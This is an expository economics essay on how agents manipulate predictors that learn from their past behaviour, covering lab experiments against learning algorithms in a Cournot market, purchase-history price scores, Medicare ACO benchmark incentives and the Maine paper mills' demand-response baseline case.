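The player floods the market once, and the program responds by producing nothing in the next round. The player, who left the comment "tricked him", then profits for three rounds while the program recovers. The best possible cycle, which Burkhard Schipper worked out separately, is to produce 108, 68, 54 and 41, and it earns only 2 points more per round than the player's cycle.

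The person earns about 60 points more per round from the cycle than from steady leadership, and the program earns about 300 fewer. The cycle works because the program remembers only one round, so a single move made to mislead it completely determines its next move.

### What a full record changed

Fictitious play has the same aim as best reply but uses the whole history of the game, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of memory. People earned almost as much against fictitious play as against best reply, and the difference of 33 points per round is smaller than the statistical uncertainty in either estimate. But the program did better with the longer memory. Its profit settled above 1,000 points per round, higher than any other program's, and only 11% of repeat players led it consistently.

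A rough calculation, ignoring random errors and the program's small initial weights, shows why a long record makes leading harder. Suppose both firms make 36 units for 20 rounds and the person then switches to 54 for the last 20. Best reply drops to 27 units after one round, and the person earns 2,754 more points than by staying at 36. Fictitious play responds to the average of the person's past output, which is still below 45 when the game ends, so the person loses about 3,620 points by switching. Against fictitious play, a rise of only 3 units would gain the person just 164 points over the 20 rounds.

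How quickly a person can teach fictitious play depends on when they start leading. The program's initial weights count for only about four and a half observations, so a person who leads from the first round can teach it almost as quickly as they could teach best reply. A 40-round game that begins with an almost empty record is therefore a weak test of long memory.

In a longer game, the person can exploit full memory with a single well-timed switch, as in the Top-then-Bottom game. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the person makes 80 units for the first 250 and 50 for the rest:

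| Person's plan | Person's profit per round | Program's profit per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both make 36 units | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Lead with 54 units, either program | 1,458 | 729 |
| The four-round cycle, against best reply | 1,520 | 421 |
| 80 units and then 50, against fictitious play | About 1,600 | About 640 |

The last plan earns the person more than any plan can against best reply, but it does less damage to the program than the cycle does. So which memory is easier to exploit depends on whether one measures the manipulator's gain or the predictor's loss. No player in a 40-round experiment could have used the last plan to this extent.

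Dürsch and colleagues also ran a version in which the screen showed players only the previous round. These players made slightly less against best reply (49.2 units instead of 52.0) and fictitious play (43.6 instead of 46.1). The researchers suggest that a longer record of a program's responses makes the program easier to steer, but this version had only 81 first-time players, divided among five programs, and neither difference is much larger than its uncertainty.

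### Why the imitator was so hard to beat

Imitation remembers as little as best reply does, yet people earned 814 points less per round against it. In this market a little algebra explains the result. If the person makes x units and the imitator makes y, the person's lead in profit for that round is

(108 − x − y)(x − y) = (108x − x²) − (108y − y²)

Call 108q − q² the *strength* of a quantity q. The person gets ahead only by choosing a stronger quantity than the imitator's, and the lead equals the difference in strength. The imitator then copies that quantity, so the person has to find a still stronger one to get ahead again. The strongest quantity is 54, so all the person's leads together can't exceed

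(54 − y₀)²

where y₀ is the imitator's first quantity. If it starts at 40, the person can finish at most 196 points ahead, however long the game lasts. At the laboratory's exchange rate of 9,000 points to the euro, this is about two cents.

For the same reason, the imitator never switches to a quantity that earned less than its own, so the person can't get it to make less than 40. The person's best steady plan is to make 34 units, which earns them 1,156 points per round while the imitator earns 1,360. Many players instead tried to get ahead by making more, but the imitator copied their high quantities and both sides' profits fell over the game.

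The random errors changed this slightly because a programming mistake made them half a unit too low on average. An imitator that is ahead repeats its own last quantity, so these errors could accumulate and lower its quantity over time. In repeat games, 16% of players started with low quantities against the imitator, compared with 1% in first games, perhaps because they had learned that high quantities only made it more aggressive. Even with the help of the errors, the best players earned less than 1,296 points per round.

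### Where copying fails

In *Unbeatable Imitation*, three of the same economists, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), then studied how well copying works in other symmetric games, in which both players have the same actions and payoffs. They pit the imitator against the toughest opponent they can define, one that knows the imitator's rule and first move, can plan any distance ahead, and aims only to maximise its total lead over the imitator.

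They call the imitator a *money pump* if this lead can grow for ever. They prove that, in a game with finitely many actions, this can happen only if there is a set of actions in which each one earns less than some other action in the set when the two are played against each other.

The proof first shows that the opponent gains nothing by losing a round. The imitator doesn't react to such a loss, so the opponent would have done better to match the imitator's action and tie. To win a round, the opponent has to play an action that beats the imitator's current one, and the imitator then copies it. With finitely many actions, the opponent can keep winning only if the winning actions eventually form a loop.

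Rock–paper–scissors has such a loop. If the imitator starts with rock, the opponent plays paper, then scissors, then rock, and wins every round. A game with two actions can't have one, because two actions can't each beat the other. In the game of chicken, for example, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves earns 4, and the other earns 1. The opponent can therefore gain a lead of 3 by going straight once. The imitator then goes straight for ever, and if the opponent does the same, both earn nothing.

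The market game, price competition and contributions to a public good have no such loops in the versions that Duersch and colleagues study. In many of these games, the total lead can't exceed the largest lead possible in a single round.

The guarantee depends on the imitator comparing payoffs correctly. Tsakas (2014), in *Beatable Imitation in Symmetric Games With Perturbed Payoffs*, shows that even tiny random changes in payoffs can make the imitator a money pump in some games where it was otherwise safe. For example, suppose rock–paper–scissors is changed so that rock and scissors tie. An imitator that reaches scissors then stays there, so the opponent can win at most twice. But if the payoffs also vary slightly at random, rock will appear to beat scissors about half the time. The opponent can keep playing rock until the imitator copies it, win with paper and then scissors, and start again,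 winning about half the rounds for as long as the game lasts.

### Short memory or a better rule?

A comparison of best reply and imitation shows that a one-round memory doesn't by itself protect a learner. The best-reply program responds to every quantity the person chooses, so the person can move it to any quantity its formula allows. The imitation program ignores any action that earned less than its own, so it can't be led to a quantity that loses to its current one. This filter fails in rock–paper–scissors, where an opponent who knows the rule can beat either program in every round.

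A longer memory might even weaken the protection. Dürsch and colleagues cite a result by Carlos Alós-Ferrer about markets in which every firm imitates. If the firms remember only the last round and sometimes make small mistakes, they end up at 54 units, where none makes a profit. If they remember several rounds, they can end up anywhere between 36 and 54, because a firm may recall that a smaller quantity once earned more and return to it. This raises its profit but lets its rival get ahead. The experiment did not test an imitating program with a longer memory against people.

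The theorem limits how far the imitator can fall behind its opponent, but doesn't guarantee it a minimum payoff. A firm that cares about its own profit would usually prefer earning 1,000 points per round, as the fictitious-play program did, to tying its opponent at close to zero.

### Small rewards and unfamiliar opponents

The players had little reason to look for the best plan. Leading for 40 rounds earns 6,480 points more than making 36 units throughout, which was worth 72 cents to a paid player. Switching from leadership to the four-round cycle would have added about 28 cents. Some players found these plans, so people can discover them, but the number who didn't is weak evidence of what a firm would do if it had months to experiment and large profits at stake.

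Pay still affected how people played. Duersch and colleagues compared first games under four arrangements:

| Setting | Reward | Average quantity | Average total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online | High score only | 48.7 | 40,283 |
| Laboratory | High score only | 48.9 | 40,580 |
| Laboratory | High score and a fixed €10 | 48.2 | 39,856 |
| Laboratory | High score and pay for points | 43.1 | 44,633 |

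The paid players were less aggressive than the unpaid players and, after adjusting for the program they faced, earned significantly more. Some of the overproduction online may therefore have been careless play, and the averages for unpaid players probably overstate how often people deliberately tried to lead. The paid group had only 50 people across five programs, too few to compare the programs precisely.

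People also play differently against programs than against other people. Players in this experiment produced about 33% more than the equilibrium quantity of 36, or 17% more in the paid sessions. In an earlier experiment with a similar market, pairs of people produced about 9% less than the equilibrium quantity. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may feel less obliged to be fair to a computer, or may expect another person to retaliate. The results are therefore better evidence about automated predictors than about human ones.

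### Games in which one side's gain is the other's loss

In the market game, a person gives up little by teaching the program, since switching from 36 units to 54 still earns 972 points in the first round. Teaching requires giving up more in a game like matching pennies, where the person loses every round that confirms the program's prediction.

Spiliopoulos (2008), in *Humans versus computer algorithms in repeated mixed strategy games*, studied a game in which players have to randomise to avoid exploitation. Participants played 100 rounds against each of three programs designed to exploit patterns in human play. A later paper on this design, *Strategic adaptation of humans playing computer algorithms in a repeated constant-sum game*, finds that people changed both how often they chose each action and how their choices depended on recent rounds. This shows that they adapted to their opponents,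 but it doesn't by itself show that they planted false patterns, because someone only trying to become less predictable would also change in both ways.

Other experiments have given mixed results. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (2008), Shachat and Swarthout had people play one of two games against either a reinforcement learning program or a program that also learns from the payoffs of actions it didn't take. The programs were more sensitive to exploitable play than people were. According to Dürsch and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found that the programs' responses were too small to raise their payoffs significantly, and that people played much the same against a program as against another person. They also cite Giorgio Coricelli's finding that people could exploit a biased version of fictitious play in small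 zero-sum games.

### Varying what the predictor sees

A more direct way to study memory is to keep the game the same and change how much of the past the predictor sees. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* describes an experiment of this kind with 112 students at the University of Trento, who first played each other for at least 20 rounds. In one group, of 58 students, the first player saw how often the second had chosen each action so far, which corresponds to weighting all past rounds equally. In the other, of 54, the first player saw only the second player's latest action, which corresponds to a sliding window of one round. Participants then wrote simple strategies for a computer to play. For the second player's role, they chose a fixed probability of cooperating, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

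More recent work has reversed the roles, so that the machine steers and the person is the predictor. The machine benefits from information about how people adjust. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested three learning algorithms in games with people whose objectives only partly conflicted with the machine's. The researchers could select which of several equilibria the two sides reached by choosing how the machine adapted.

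*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and Q-learning programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. These programs estimate the long-term value of each action from experience. They tended to cooperate less than people, particularly when cooperation was risky. But people and programs played in separate experiments, so we can't tell from the comparison whether a person could learn to exploit a Q-learner.

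## Purchase-history scores that set a customer's price

Many firms score customers on past purchases and use the scores to decide what to offer them and at what price. Liberty Street Economics' *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2022) gives the example of Customer Lifetime Value, which firms use to target ads, prices and service levels. Customers usually can't see such scores. A customer who makes a large purchase may look willing to pay more and face a higher price next time, so customers who understand this have a reason to buy less now. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Here the firm is the predictor, and the customer is a manipulator who wants the firm's estimate of their willingness to pay to be low.

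### How far one purchase moves later estimates

Suppose the firm uses exponential decay with a gain of α, and the customer buys one unit less than she otherwise would. The next estimate falls by α, and the effect shrinks by the factor 1 − α in each later round. If she values each round at δ times the one before, the total effect, counted from the first estimate that changes, is

α + δα(1 − α) + δ²α(1 − α)² + … = α/(1 − δ(1 − α))

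| Rule | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.999 | δ = 0.9999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential decay, α = 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exponential decay, α = 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Exponential decay, α = 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Equal weighting after 1,000 observations | 0.02 | 0.60 | 2.0 |

As δ approaches 1, the total approaches 1 for every fixed gain, because an observation's weights over its lifetime add up to 1. A low gain therefore deters only impatient manipulators. Under equal weighting, an observation's weight falls so slowly that its total influence grows without limit, so a very patient manipulator can benefit more than under exponential decay.

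Suppose a customer buys 10 − p units at a price of p. The firm estimates the 10 by adding the price to the number of units she buys, and charges half its estimate, which would be the most profitable price if she were honest. At first, she pays 5 per unit and buys 5 units. Buying d fewer units once costs her d²/2, since the units she gives up first are worth barely more than their price, but it lowers the price of all her later purchases. With δ = 0.95, her best one-off cut is about 2 units when α is 0.2, 1.2 units when it is 0.05 and 0.4 units when it is 0.01. Under equal weighting after 1,000 observations, it is about 0.05 units.

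### When firms expect customers to hold back

The firm in this example takes purchases at face value, but the firms in *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas, 2019) know that customers may buy less now to get lower prices later. One customer buys from a series of firms, each of which meets her once. Her willingness to pay changes over time but tends to return to a long-run average. A data broker records her purchases with some error and combines them into a score that gives exponentially less weight to older purchases. Each firm sees only the current score and sets the price that maximises its expected revenue.

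A naive customer, who ignores her score, buys one more unit for each unit rise in her willingness to pay. A strategic customer increases her purchases by less than one unit. When she values the goods highly, she buys more of them, so a lower price is worth more to her and she cuts back further to get it. Her purchases are therefore less informative about her willingness to pay.

Firms anticipate that the customer will cut her purchases, so she doesn't fool them on average. They still have to charge her less, because she buys less at any given price. *Ratings-Based Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas, 2017), an earlier draft of the paper, proves that the average price is between a third and a half of her average willingness to pay. It would be exactly half if she ignored the score.

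### Why firms prefer a longer memory

If firms could see every recorded purchase, they could use Bayes' rule to calculate how quickly to discount old ones. A score with that discount rate loses no useful information. Bonatti and Cisternas show that firms can do better with a score that discounts old purchases more slowly.

A longer memory gives the customer more reason to hold back, because each purchase affects prices for longer. But it also makes the score a poorer guide to her current willingness to pay, so firms adjust prices less when the score changes, which gives her less reason to hold back. Near the Bayesian discount rate, the second effect is stronger, so her purchases reveal more about her willingness to pay. A small departure from that rate barely reduces firms' accuracy, for the same reason that small errors in the gain mattered little when nobody was manipulating.

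The size of the benefit depends on the setting. The table below comes from solving the draft's equations for a customer whose willingness to pay moves halfway back to its average each year. She discounts the future by about 7% a year, and the broker records her purchases fairly precisely. The last row gives the firms' revenue from tailoring prices to her, with the naive case set to 100:

| | Naive customer, best score | Strategic customer, score equivalent to the full record | Strategic customer, score that earns most from tailoring |
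| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for a purchase to lose half its weight | 9 weeks | 12 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Extra units bought per unit rise in willingness to pay | 1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Squared error, as a share of the variance in willingness to pay | 18% | 25% | 31% |
| Revenue from tailoring prices | 100 | 53 | 55 |

Firms do best here with a memory two and a half times as long as the Bayesian one. The longer memory raises squared error by about a fifth, but it makes purchases respond more to willingness to pay. The customer's manipulation cuts revenue from tailoring by 47 points, and the longer memory recovers only 2 of them.

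### Who gains from the score

The customer pays lower prices on average, but she buys less than she would like and pays more when she values the goods most. Bonatti and Cisternas show that if her average willingness to pay is high enough, the lower average price outweighs these drawbacks and she benefits from having her purchases tracked. Firms selling to such customers would earn more if no firm had any data. When average willingness to pay is low, firms gain from the score and customers lose. The combined gain to both sides is always highest when the score carries no information.

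In the example above, both scores for the strategic customer benefit firms only if average willingness to pay is less than about one standard deviation above zero. They benefit customers only if the average is more than about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. Between these levels, both sides lose. Firms therefore benefit only where the model is least realistic. When the average is one standard deviation above zero, willingness to pay is negative about a sixth of the time, and the model allows negative prices and purchases.

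Customers' preferred memory length also depends on their patience. In the draft's simulations, patient customers got the lowest average prices when the score had a long memory, while impatient customers got them when it had a short one. This is consistent with the discounted-influence formula, since an impatient customer has little reason to distort a score that responds slowly.

These results apply when the customer can see her score. If she can't, she infers from a high price that her score is high and that later prices will probably be high too. She then expects to buy few units later, so a future discount is worth less to her and she has less reason to cut back now. Her purchases therefore respond less to the current price, which lets firms charge more. Bonatti and Cisternas find that a hidden score lowers her welfare, sometimes below that of a naive customer. According to Liberty Street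 Economics, teaching customers about scoring without letting them see their scores may therefore leave them worse off.

### When the incentive to impress is useful

The discounted-influence formula also appears in Bengt Holmström's model of *career concerns*, in which a worker tries to look able so that employers will pay her more later. Her output is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. They pay her what they expect her to produce.

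If ability drifts as a random walk, employers' estimates settle into exponential decay with the best gain derived earlier for honest data. One more unit of output raises all her later wages, starting in the next round, by a discounted total of

δα/(1 − δ(1 − α))

If effort e costs her e²/2, this is also the effort she chooses. With δ = 0.95, her effort is 0.79 when α is 0.2, 0.49 when α is 0.05 and 0.16 when α is 0.01. The efficient level is 1, where the last unit of effort costs as much as it produces. The faster ability drifts, the faster employers learn from new output and the harder she works. If ability never changes, the gain and her effort both shrink towards zero.

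Employers who want effort benefit from a short memory, while firms that want customers to buy freely may prefer a long one. Employers in Holmström's model can also correct for the distortion more easily. The worker knows no more about her ability than they do, so they can work out how much effort she will make and subtract it from her output. Customers know their own willingness to pay and reduce their purchases by different amounts, so correcting for the average reduction still leaves errors in individual scores.

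### Promising to use less of the data

Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik study this kind of error in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). They show that a predictor who can commit to a rule in advance should respond less to the data than would be best once the data have arrived.

A simplified example shows why. A lender estimates each applicant's reliability by multiplying a credit record by a weight w. Applicants pad their records in proportion to w, but some find padding easier than others. Suppose reliability has a variance of 1, and padding has a variance of w² and is unrelated to reliability. Both average zero. The lender's squared error is then

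(1 − w)² + w⁴

where the first term comes from underusing the true differences between applicants and the second from padding. Once the records exist, the most accurate weight is 1/(1 + w²), where w is the weight that applicants expected.

| Lender's policy | Weight applicants expect | Weight the lender uses | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the best weight for the records it receives, as applicants expect | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
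| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Makes the same promise but breaks it | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The promise reduces the error because it discourages padding. But once applicants have acted on it, the lender can reduce the error further by breaking it. If applicants expect this, they pad more, and the error ends up at 0.32.

Ian Ball's work on scoring extends the idea to several kinds of data. In his model, the most accurate score underweights some features to discourage people from distorting them, and overweights others so that the score is still right on average.

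### Responding slowly

A predictor can also weaken the incentive to manipulate by waiting before it uses new data. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study a learner that commits to a rule and then deals repeatedly with one patient agent who knows it. If the learner ignores everything from the latest D rounds, nothing the agent does now can affect its treatment until D rounds later. With payoffs between 0 and 1, everything from then on is worth at most

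δ^D/(1 − δ)

to the agent today. It will therefore never sacrifice more than this in the current round, and the learner can treat its behaviour as honest apart from small errors. To keep the sacrifice below 0.01, their formula gives a delay of about 150 rounds when δ is 0.95, 920 when it is 0.99 and 11,500 when it is 0.999.

Against an impatient manipulator, delay can deter manipulation with less loss of accuracy than a low gain. In the earlier random-walk example, the noise variance is 1 and the drift variance is 0.01 per round. With δ = 0.95 and a gain of 0.05, waiting 22 rounds reduces the manipulator's discounted influence from 0.51 to 0.17. Lowering the gain to 0.01 without delay has the same effect, but it gives a squared error of 0.50, compared with about 0.34 for the delayed estimate.

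Haghtalab and colleagues apply the method to a seller who wants to learn how much a returning buyer will pay. The seller tests the middle of the range of possible values, then narrows the range while allowing for a small lie. Between tests, it charges a price low enough that the buyer will almost certainly accept. As the range narrows, this safe price rises. If the buyer's value never changes, the seller's total loss over T sales grows roughly as

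log T + H log H

where H = 1/(1 − δ) measures the buyer's patience. The second term doesn't grow with T, so the average loss per sale becomes negligible in a long relationship.

The seller can lose much of its potential revenue if the relationship is short. Suppose the buyer values the good at 0.6, has δ = 0.95 and answers every test honestly. A seller that follows the published steps gives the good away between the first few tests. Over the first 745 sales, which include seven tests, it earns about 60% less than it could have by charging 0.6 throughout.

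The method also works only if agents are likely to leave soon. A customer who discounts the future by only 7% a year has a horizon of about 14 years, and the delay would have to be several times that long. Selling to her more often doesn't help, because it moves her discount factor per sale, δ, closer to 1.

### Whether the predictor can keep its promise

All of these defences require ignoring useful information, so whoever makes the predictions will be tempted to cheat. In the pricing example, if most firms use the 30-week score but one secretly obtains the full record, that firm's squared error falls from 31% to 24% of the variance and its revenue from tailoring prices rises by about 7%. Customers don't change their behaviour in response to one firm they deal with only once. If every firm reasons this way, none will keep its promise to use only the 30-week score. Lenders who share credit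 records face the same problem, since one lender's restraint does little to discourage padding.

One solution is to have a broker hold the data and show firms only the score. In Bonatti and Cisternas' model, firms use the score to maximise profit, but they can't undo its weighting because they never see the individual purchases. Ball similarly finds that a decision-maker who sees only a well-designed score can predict better than one who sees all the data. But any single firm would pay extra for the detailed record, so the broker must resist selling it. The broker could remove that temptation by deleting the record after each update.

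Making the rule public can also help. Tan's *Price Discrimination With Manipulable Observables* compares sellers who offer personalised prices covertly with sellers who must post them openly, where buyers can manipulate the data in both cases. Covert sellers can separate buyers only into coarse groups, whereas with posted prices every buyer pays a personalised price. A seller may therefore gain from being unable to change its prices secretly, and Tan finds that buyers don't always lose. Regulations often fix the weight that public payment rules give to last year's results, so these rules may be easier to commit to than a private firm's pricing policy.

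Work since Haghtalab and colleagues' paper suggests that clever learning can't easily replace commitment. In 2024, Nivasini Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and others studied games in which both sides choose their learning algorithms strategically. In some games, when only one side knows the game fully, the less informed side can't secure its Stackelberg value in any pure-strategy equilibrium.

The loss from a broken promise depends on the setting. In the pricing example, firms that can't commit end up with the equivalent of the full-record score and lose only 2 of the 55 points they earned from tailoring prices. In the lending example, the squared error rises by about a tenth. The slow learner loses more because only the delay keeps the agent nearly honest.

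## Payment baselines set from a participant's own past

Some public programmes pay participants for doing better than expected, where the expectation is often based on their own past. A group of hospitals can earn a bonus for spending less than it used to, and a factory can earn money for using less electricity than usual. The payer is the predictor, and its forecast is called a *benchmark* or *baseline*. Participants earn more when the forecast is high, so they have a reason to spend or consume more while the payer collects its data. Because the rules are public, they know which years or days will count.

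### Why the last year before a contract mattered most

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, usually pays doctors and hospitals a fee for each service. Since 2012, its Shared Savings Program has also paid bonuses to groups of providers called *accountable care organisations*. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets a benchmark for each organisation's annual spending per patient. An organisation that spends far enough below its benchmark receives a share of the difference, half in the simplest contract.

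CMS based the benchmark for a first contract on spending in the three years before the contract began, weighting the earliest year at 10%, the next at 30% and the last at 60%. Douven, McGuire and McWilliams (2015), in *Avoiding unintended incentives in ACO payment models*, argued that these weights could encourage organisations to spend more just before a contract.

Take a three-year contract in which the organisation keeps half of its savings, and ignore discounting. An extra dollar per patient in the last year before the contract raises the benchmark by 60 cents in each contract year. The organisation keeps half of that, so it gets back 90 cents over the three years:

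| When the organisation spends the extra dollar | Returned under 10/30/60 weights | Returned under equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three years before the contract | 15 cents | 50 cents |
| Two years before | 45 cents | 50 cents |
| In the last year | 90 cents | 50 cents |
| Total for a dollar in each year | $1.50 | $1.50 |

Both rules return the same total, but recency weighting concentrates it in the final year, which is the easiest to manipulate because most groups know by then that they will join, while few know three years ahead. Under recency weighting, an organisation can also gain without raising its total spending, because postponing a dollar of treatment from the first year to the last is worth 75 cents, compared with nothing under equal weights.

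Inflating the benchmark may also cost the organisation nothing. The Incidental Economist's *ACO payment issues and alternatives* gives the example of a $1,000 scan with variable costs of $400. A hospital that does one more such scan in the last benchmark year earns $600 at once and, by the arithmetic above, $900 in later bonuses. Medicare therefore pays for both the scan that inflates the benchmark and the bonuses that result.

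Douven and colleagues estimate that an extra dollar spent in the last year returns between $1.48 and $1.90 in shared savings, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Avoiding Unintended Incentives in ACO Payment Models*. A higher sharing rate can't fully explain why this is more than the 90 cents in the simple version, because even an organisation that kept all its savings would get back only $1.80 there. Growth in the benchmark during the contract could explain some of the rest.

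Recency weighting makes the benchmark data only half a year more recent on average than equal weighting would. CMS already adjusts the two earlier years for general growth in health spending, so the more recent data help only to capture changes specific to the organisation. If spending varies independently from year to year, recency weighting also raises the variance of the benchmark by 38%, because the squared weights add up to 0.46 instead of 0.33.

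### The ratchet problem

Equal weights remove the reward for waiting until the last year, but CMS still calculates each new benchmark from the organisation's spending during the contract that just ended. An organisation that saves a dollar earns 50 cents now, then faces a benchmark that is 33 cents lower in each of the next three years. Its share of the loss over those three years is also 50 cents, so it gains nothing from saving.

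This is the ratchet effect again, with a target in place of a price. A familiar example is the Soviet factory manager who held back production because beating this year's quota meant a higher one next year. Martin Weitzman analysed the problem in 1980. Suppose a manager receives a bonus for each unit above a target, and the target then moves a fraction α of the way towards the latest output. By the discounted-influence formula, higher targets later take back α/(α + r) of the bonus for an extra unit, where r is the manager's interest rate. The manager keeps

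r/(α + r)

With an interest rate of 5%, the manager's net gain from a one-year increase in output, after accounting for higher targets later, is 5% of the bonus if the target always equals last year's output. It is 20% if each update gives last year's output a weight α of 0.2, and 83% if α is 0.01. A target that adjusts more slowly preserves more of the incentive, but it also pays the manager for longer when output rises for reasons unrelated to effort.

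The Medicare version depends on which years count towards the next benchmark. The table below shows the organisation's net gain from saving a dollar, in cents, if it renews its contract once and stays below its benchmark. The last two rows describe the five-year contracts that CMS introduced in 2019, in which only the last three years count:

| Rule for the next benchmark | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
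| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-year contract, 10/30/60 weights | +35 | +5 | −40 | | |
| Three-year contract, equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Five-year contract, equal weights on the last three years | +50 | +50 | −33 | −33 | −33 |
| The same, with half of the benchmark based on regional spending | +50 | +50 | +8 | +8 | +8 |

The first three rows each add up to zero because lower benchmarks later cancel what the organisation gains by saving a dollar every year. The weights only determine in which years saving pays. Discounting at 5% a year raises the second row's total slightly, to a gain of 5 to 9 cents per dollar saved. The last row is better because other providers' spending determines half of the benchmark.

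These figures leave out the fees that providers lose when they treat less. A hospital that avoids the $1,000 scan loses the $1,000 fee, saves $400 in costs and earns a $500 bonus, so it is $100 worse off even before the next benchmark falls.

### How the Medicare rules changed

CMS has adopted versions of several remedies that Douven and colleagues suggested, including equal weights and the use of other providers' spending. eCFR's *Resetting, adjusting, and updating the benchmark for a subsequent agreement period*, from the online edition of the US federal regulations, covers renewals up to January 2019. eCFR's *Selection of risk model* and the sections that follow it cover later contracts. The regional adjustment in the table moves the benchmark part of the way from the organisation's own past spending towards the average for its region:

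| Contract | Weights on the three base years | Part of the gap to regional spending that CMS closes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First contract, before July 2019 | 10/30/60 | None |
| Renewal in 2016 | Equal | None, but CMS adds back earlier savings |
| Renewal from 2017 to January 2019 | Equal | 25% to 70% |
| First contract, July 2019 to 2023 | 10/30/60 | 35% if the organisation spends less than its region, 15% if it spends more |
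| Renewal, July 2019 to 2023 | Equal | 15% to 50% |

CMS therefore removed recency weighting only for renewals. Under the rules in force in July 2026, equal weighting still begins only after an organisation's first contract, including for contracts that start in 2024 or later. A new entrant can still gain most by inflating its spending in the last baseline year, and the gain is larger under a longer contract. With a five-year contract and a 50% share, an extra dollar spent in that year returns $1.50 before any regional adjustment. The 35% adjustment reduces this to about 98 cents, and the 15% adjustment reduces it to about $1.28.

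The regional adjustment for contracts from July 2019 to 2023 also has a cap of 5% of national spending per patient. Once its adjustment reaches the cap, an organisation again gets the full benefit of raising its own past spending, at least until the increase brings the adjustment below the cap.

Other rules limit the effect of unusual data without changing the length of the benchmark's memory. CMS ignores any part of a patient's annual spending above the national 99th percentile, so a few extremely expensive patients can't raise the benchmark much. CMS's *Mitigating the Impact of Significant, Anomalous, and Highly Suspect Billing Activity* (2024) deals with suspicious claims from 2023, which would otherwise distort the benchmarks of contracts starting in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Removing bad observations avoids the loss of accuracy from forgetting good ones, but someone has to identify the bad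 ones first.

### Whether providers timed their savings

The best evidence comes from *Participation and Spending in the Medicare Shared Savings Program* (Cappello, 2025), which compares years that count towards the next benchmark with years that don't. Most of the uncounted years are the first two of a five-year contract. The others arose because some organisations could delay renewal by a year between 2016 and 2018, which turned a three-year contract into a four-year one whose first year didn't count.

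Cappello's main estimate uses 4,519 annual results and compares each organisation with itself at other times, adjusting for calendar year and time in the programme. The savings rate, meaning the gap between benchmark and spending as a share of the benchmark, was 0.94 percentage points higher in the uncounted years of five-year contracts, a large difference given the average rate of about 2.3%. The difference was 1.8 points for organisations that delayed renewal.

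This fits the third row of the earlier table, in which organisations gain by saving early and holding back later. But the estimate has several weaknesses:

- Most of the uncounted years fall between 2019 and 2022, when the pandemic disrupted health care and CMS was overhauling the programme. Adjusting for the calendar year removes only the effects that all organisations shared.
- An organisation's uncounted years begin at the same time as its new benchmark. A more generous benchmark would raise the savings rate even if spending stayed the same.
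- Organisations chose whether to delay renewal, and those that expected to save more may have been more likely to do so.
- Without the comparison of each organisation with itself, the 0.94-point difference falls to 0.34 and is only weakly significant.

The study suggests that participants held back savings when saving would lower their next benchmark. It does not test whether providers spent more in the year before they first joined, which is the timing Douven and colleagues warned about. Cappello's model assumes that providers spent their normal amount that year.

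Cappello also uses the model to estimate that Medicare would spend about $104 less per patient each year, or roughly 1%, if an organisation's own spending no longer directly affected its later benchmarks. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how much effort it takes to save money, so it is less certain than the difference in savings rates.

### Two paper mills in Maine

Electricity grids sometimes pay large customers to use less power when prices are high, an arrangement called *demand response*. The operator can't observe how much a customer would have used without the payment, so it pays for the difference between a baseline and the customer's meter reading. In 2007, ISO New England, which runs the region's grid, calculated baselines in two steps:

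- A new participant's first baseline was its average use in each hour over five business days.
- After that, the operator updated the baseline every day with a weighted average of the old baseline and the new reading. It skipped any day on which it had accepted the participant's offer to reduce consumption.

The exception was sensible because a factory's reading on a day when the operator pays it to cut its use is a poor measure of its normal use. But participants could choose how often to make offers, and the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour was nearly always below the market price. Anyone who offered at the minimum every day could therefore expect the operator to accept almost every offer and leave the baseline unchanged.

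The Rumford Paper mill used about 95 megawatts of electricity and normally generated nearly all of it. A consultant proposed that the mill turn down its generator during the five baseline days, buy power from the grid, and then return to normal. Investigators found that the mill cut generation by 30 to 40 megawatts, according to the federal energy regulator's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (FERC, 2013). The extra power cost $120,000, which the mill expected to recover within a week.

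From the end of July 2007 until early February 2008, Rumford made offers on every working day, nearly always at the minimum price. It ran the mill and the generator just as it had before the baseline period. Consumers paid about $3.34 million for reductions that never happened. Rumford received $2.84 million of that, and the intermediaries received the rest.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue did the same on a smaller scale. It turned down an old generator by about 3 megawatts between 7 am and 6 pm on the five baseline days, which raised its purchases from the grid from about 16 to 19 megawatts. This cost about $10,000. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) records that Lincoln then received $379,016 without reducing its consumption. Lincoln had checked with its enrolling company that accepted offers would freeze the baseline.

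### What the freeze was worth

Lincoln's baseline changed only nine times in six months, falling from 19.39 to 17.73 megawatts. If the mill's normal use was 16 megawatts throughout, the nine updates removed about half of the inflation, which implies a gain of about 7% per update. With an update every business day, the same reduction would have taken two weeks.

If the baseline had been updated daily, inflating it would have brought in about as much as 14 days of payments at the first day's rate. ISO New England paid about $5,000 for the first day, and Lincoln kept 85% of that. Lincoln would therefore have received roughly $60,000 in total, less than a fifth of what it actually got. That would still have been six times what it cost to inflate the baseline, so the failure to update explains most but not all of the damage.

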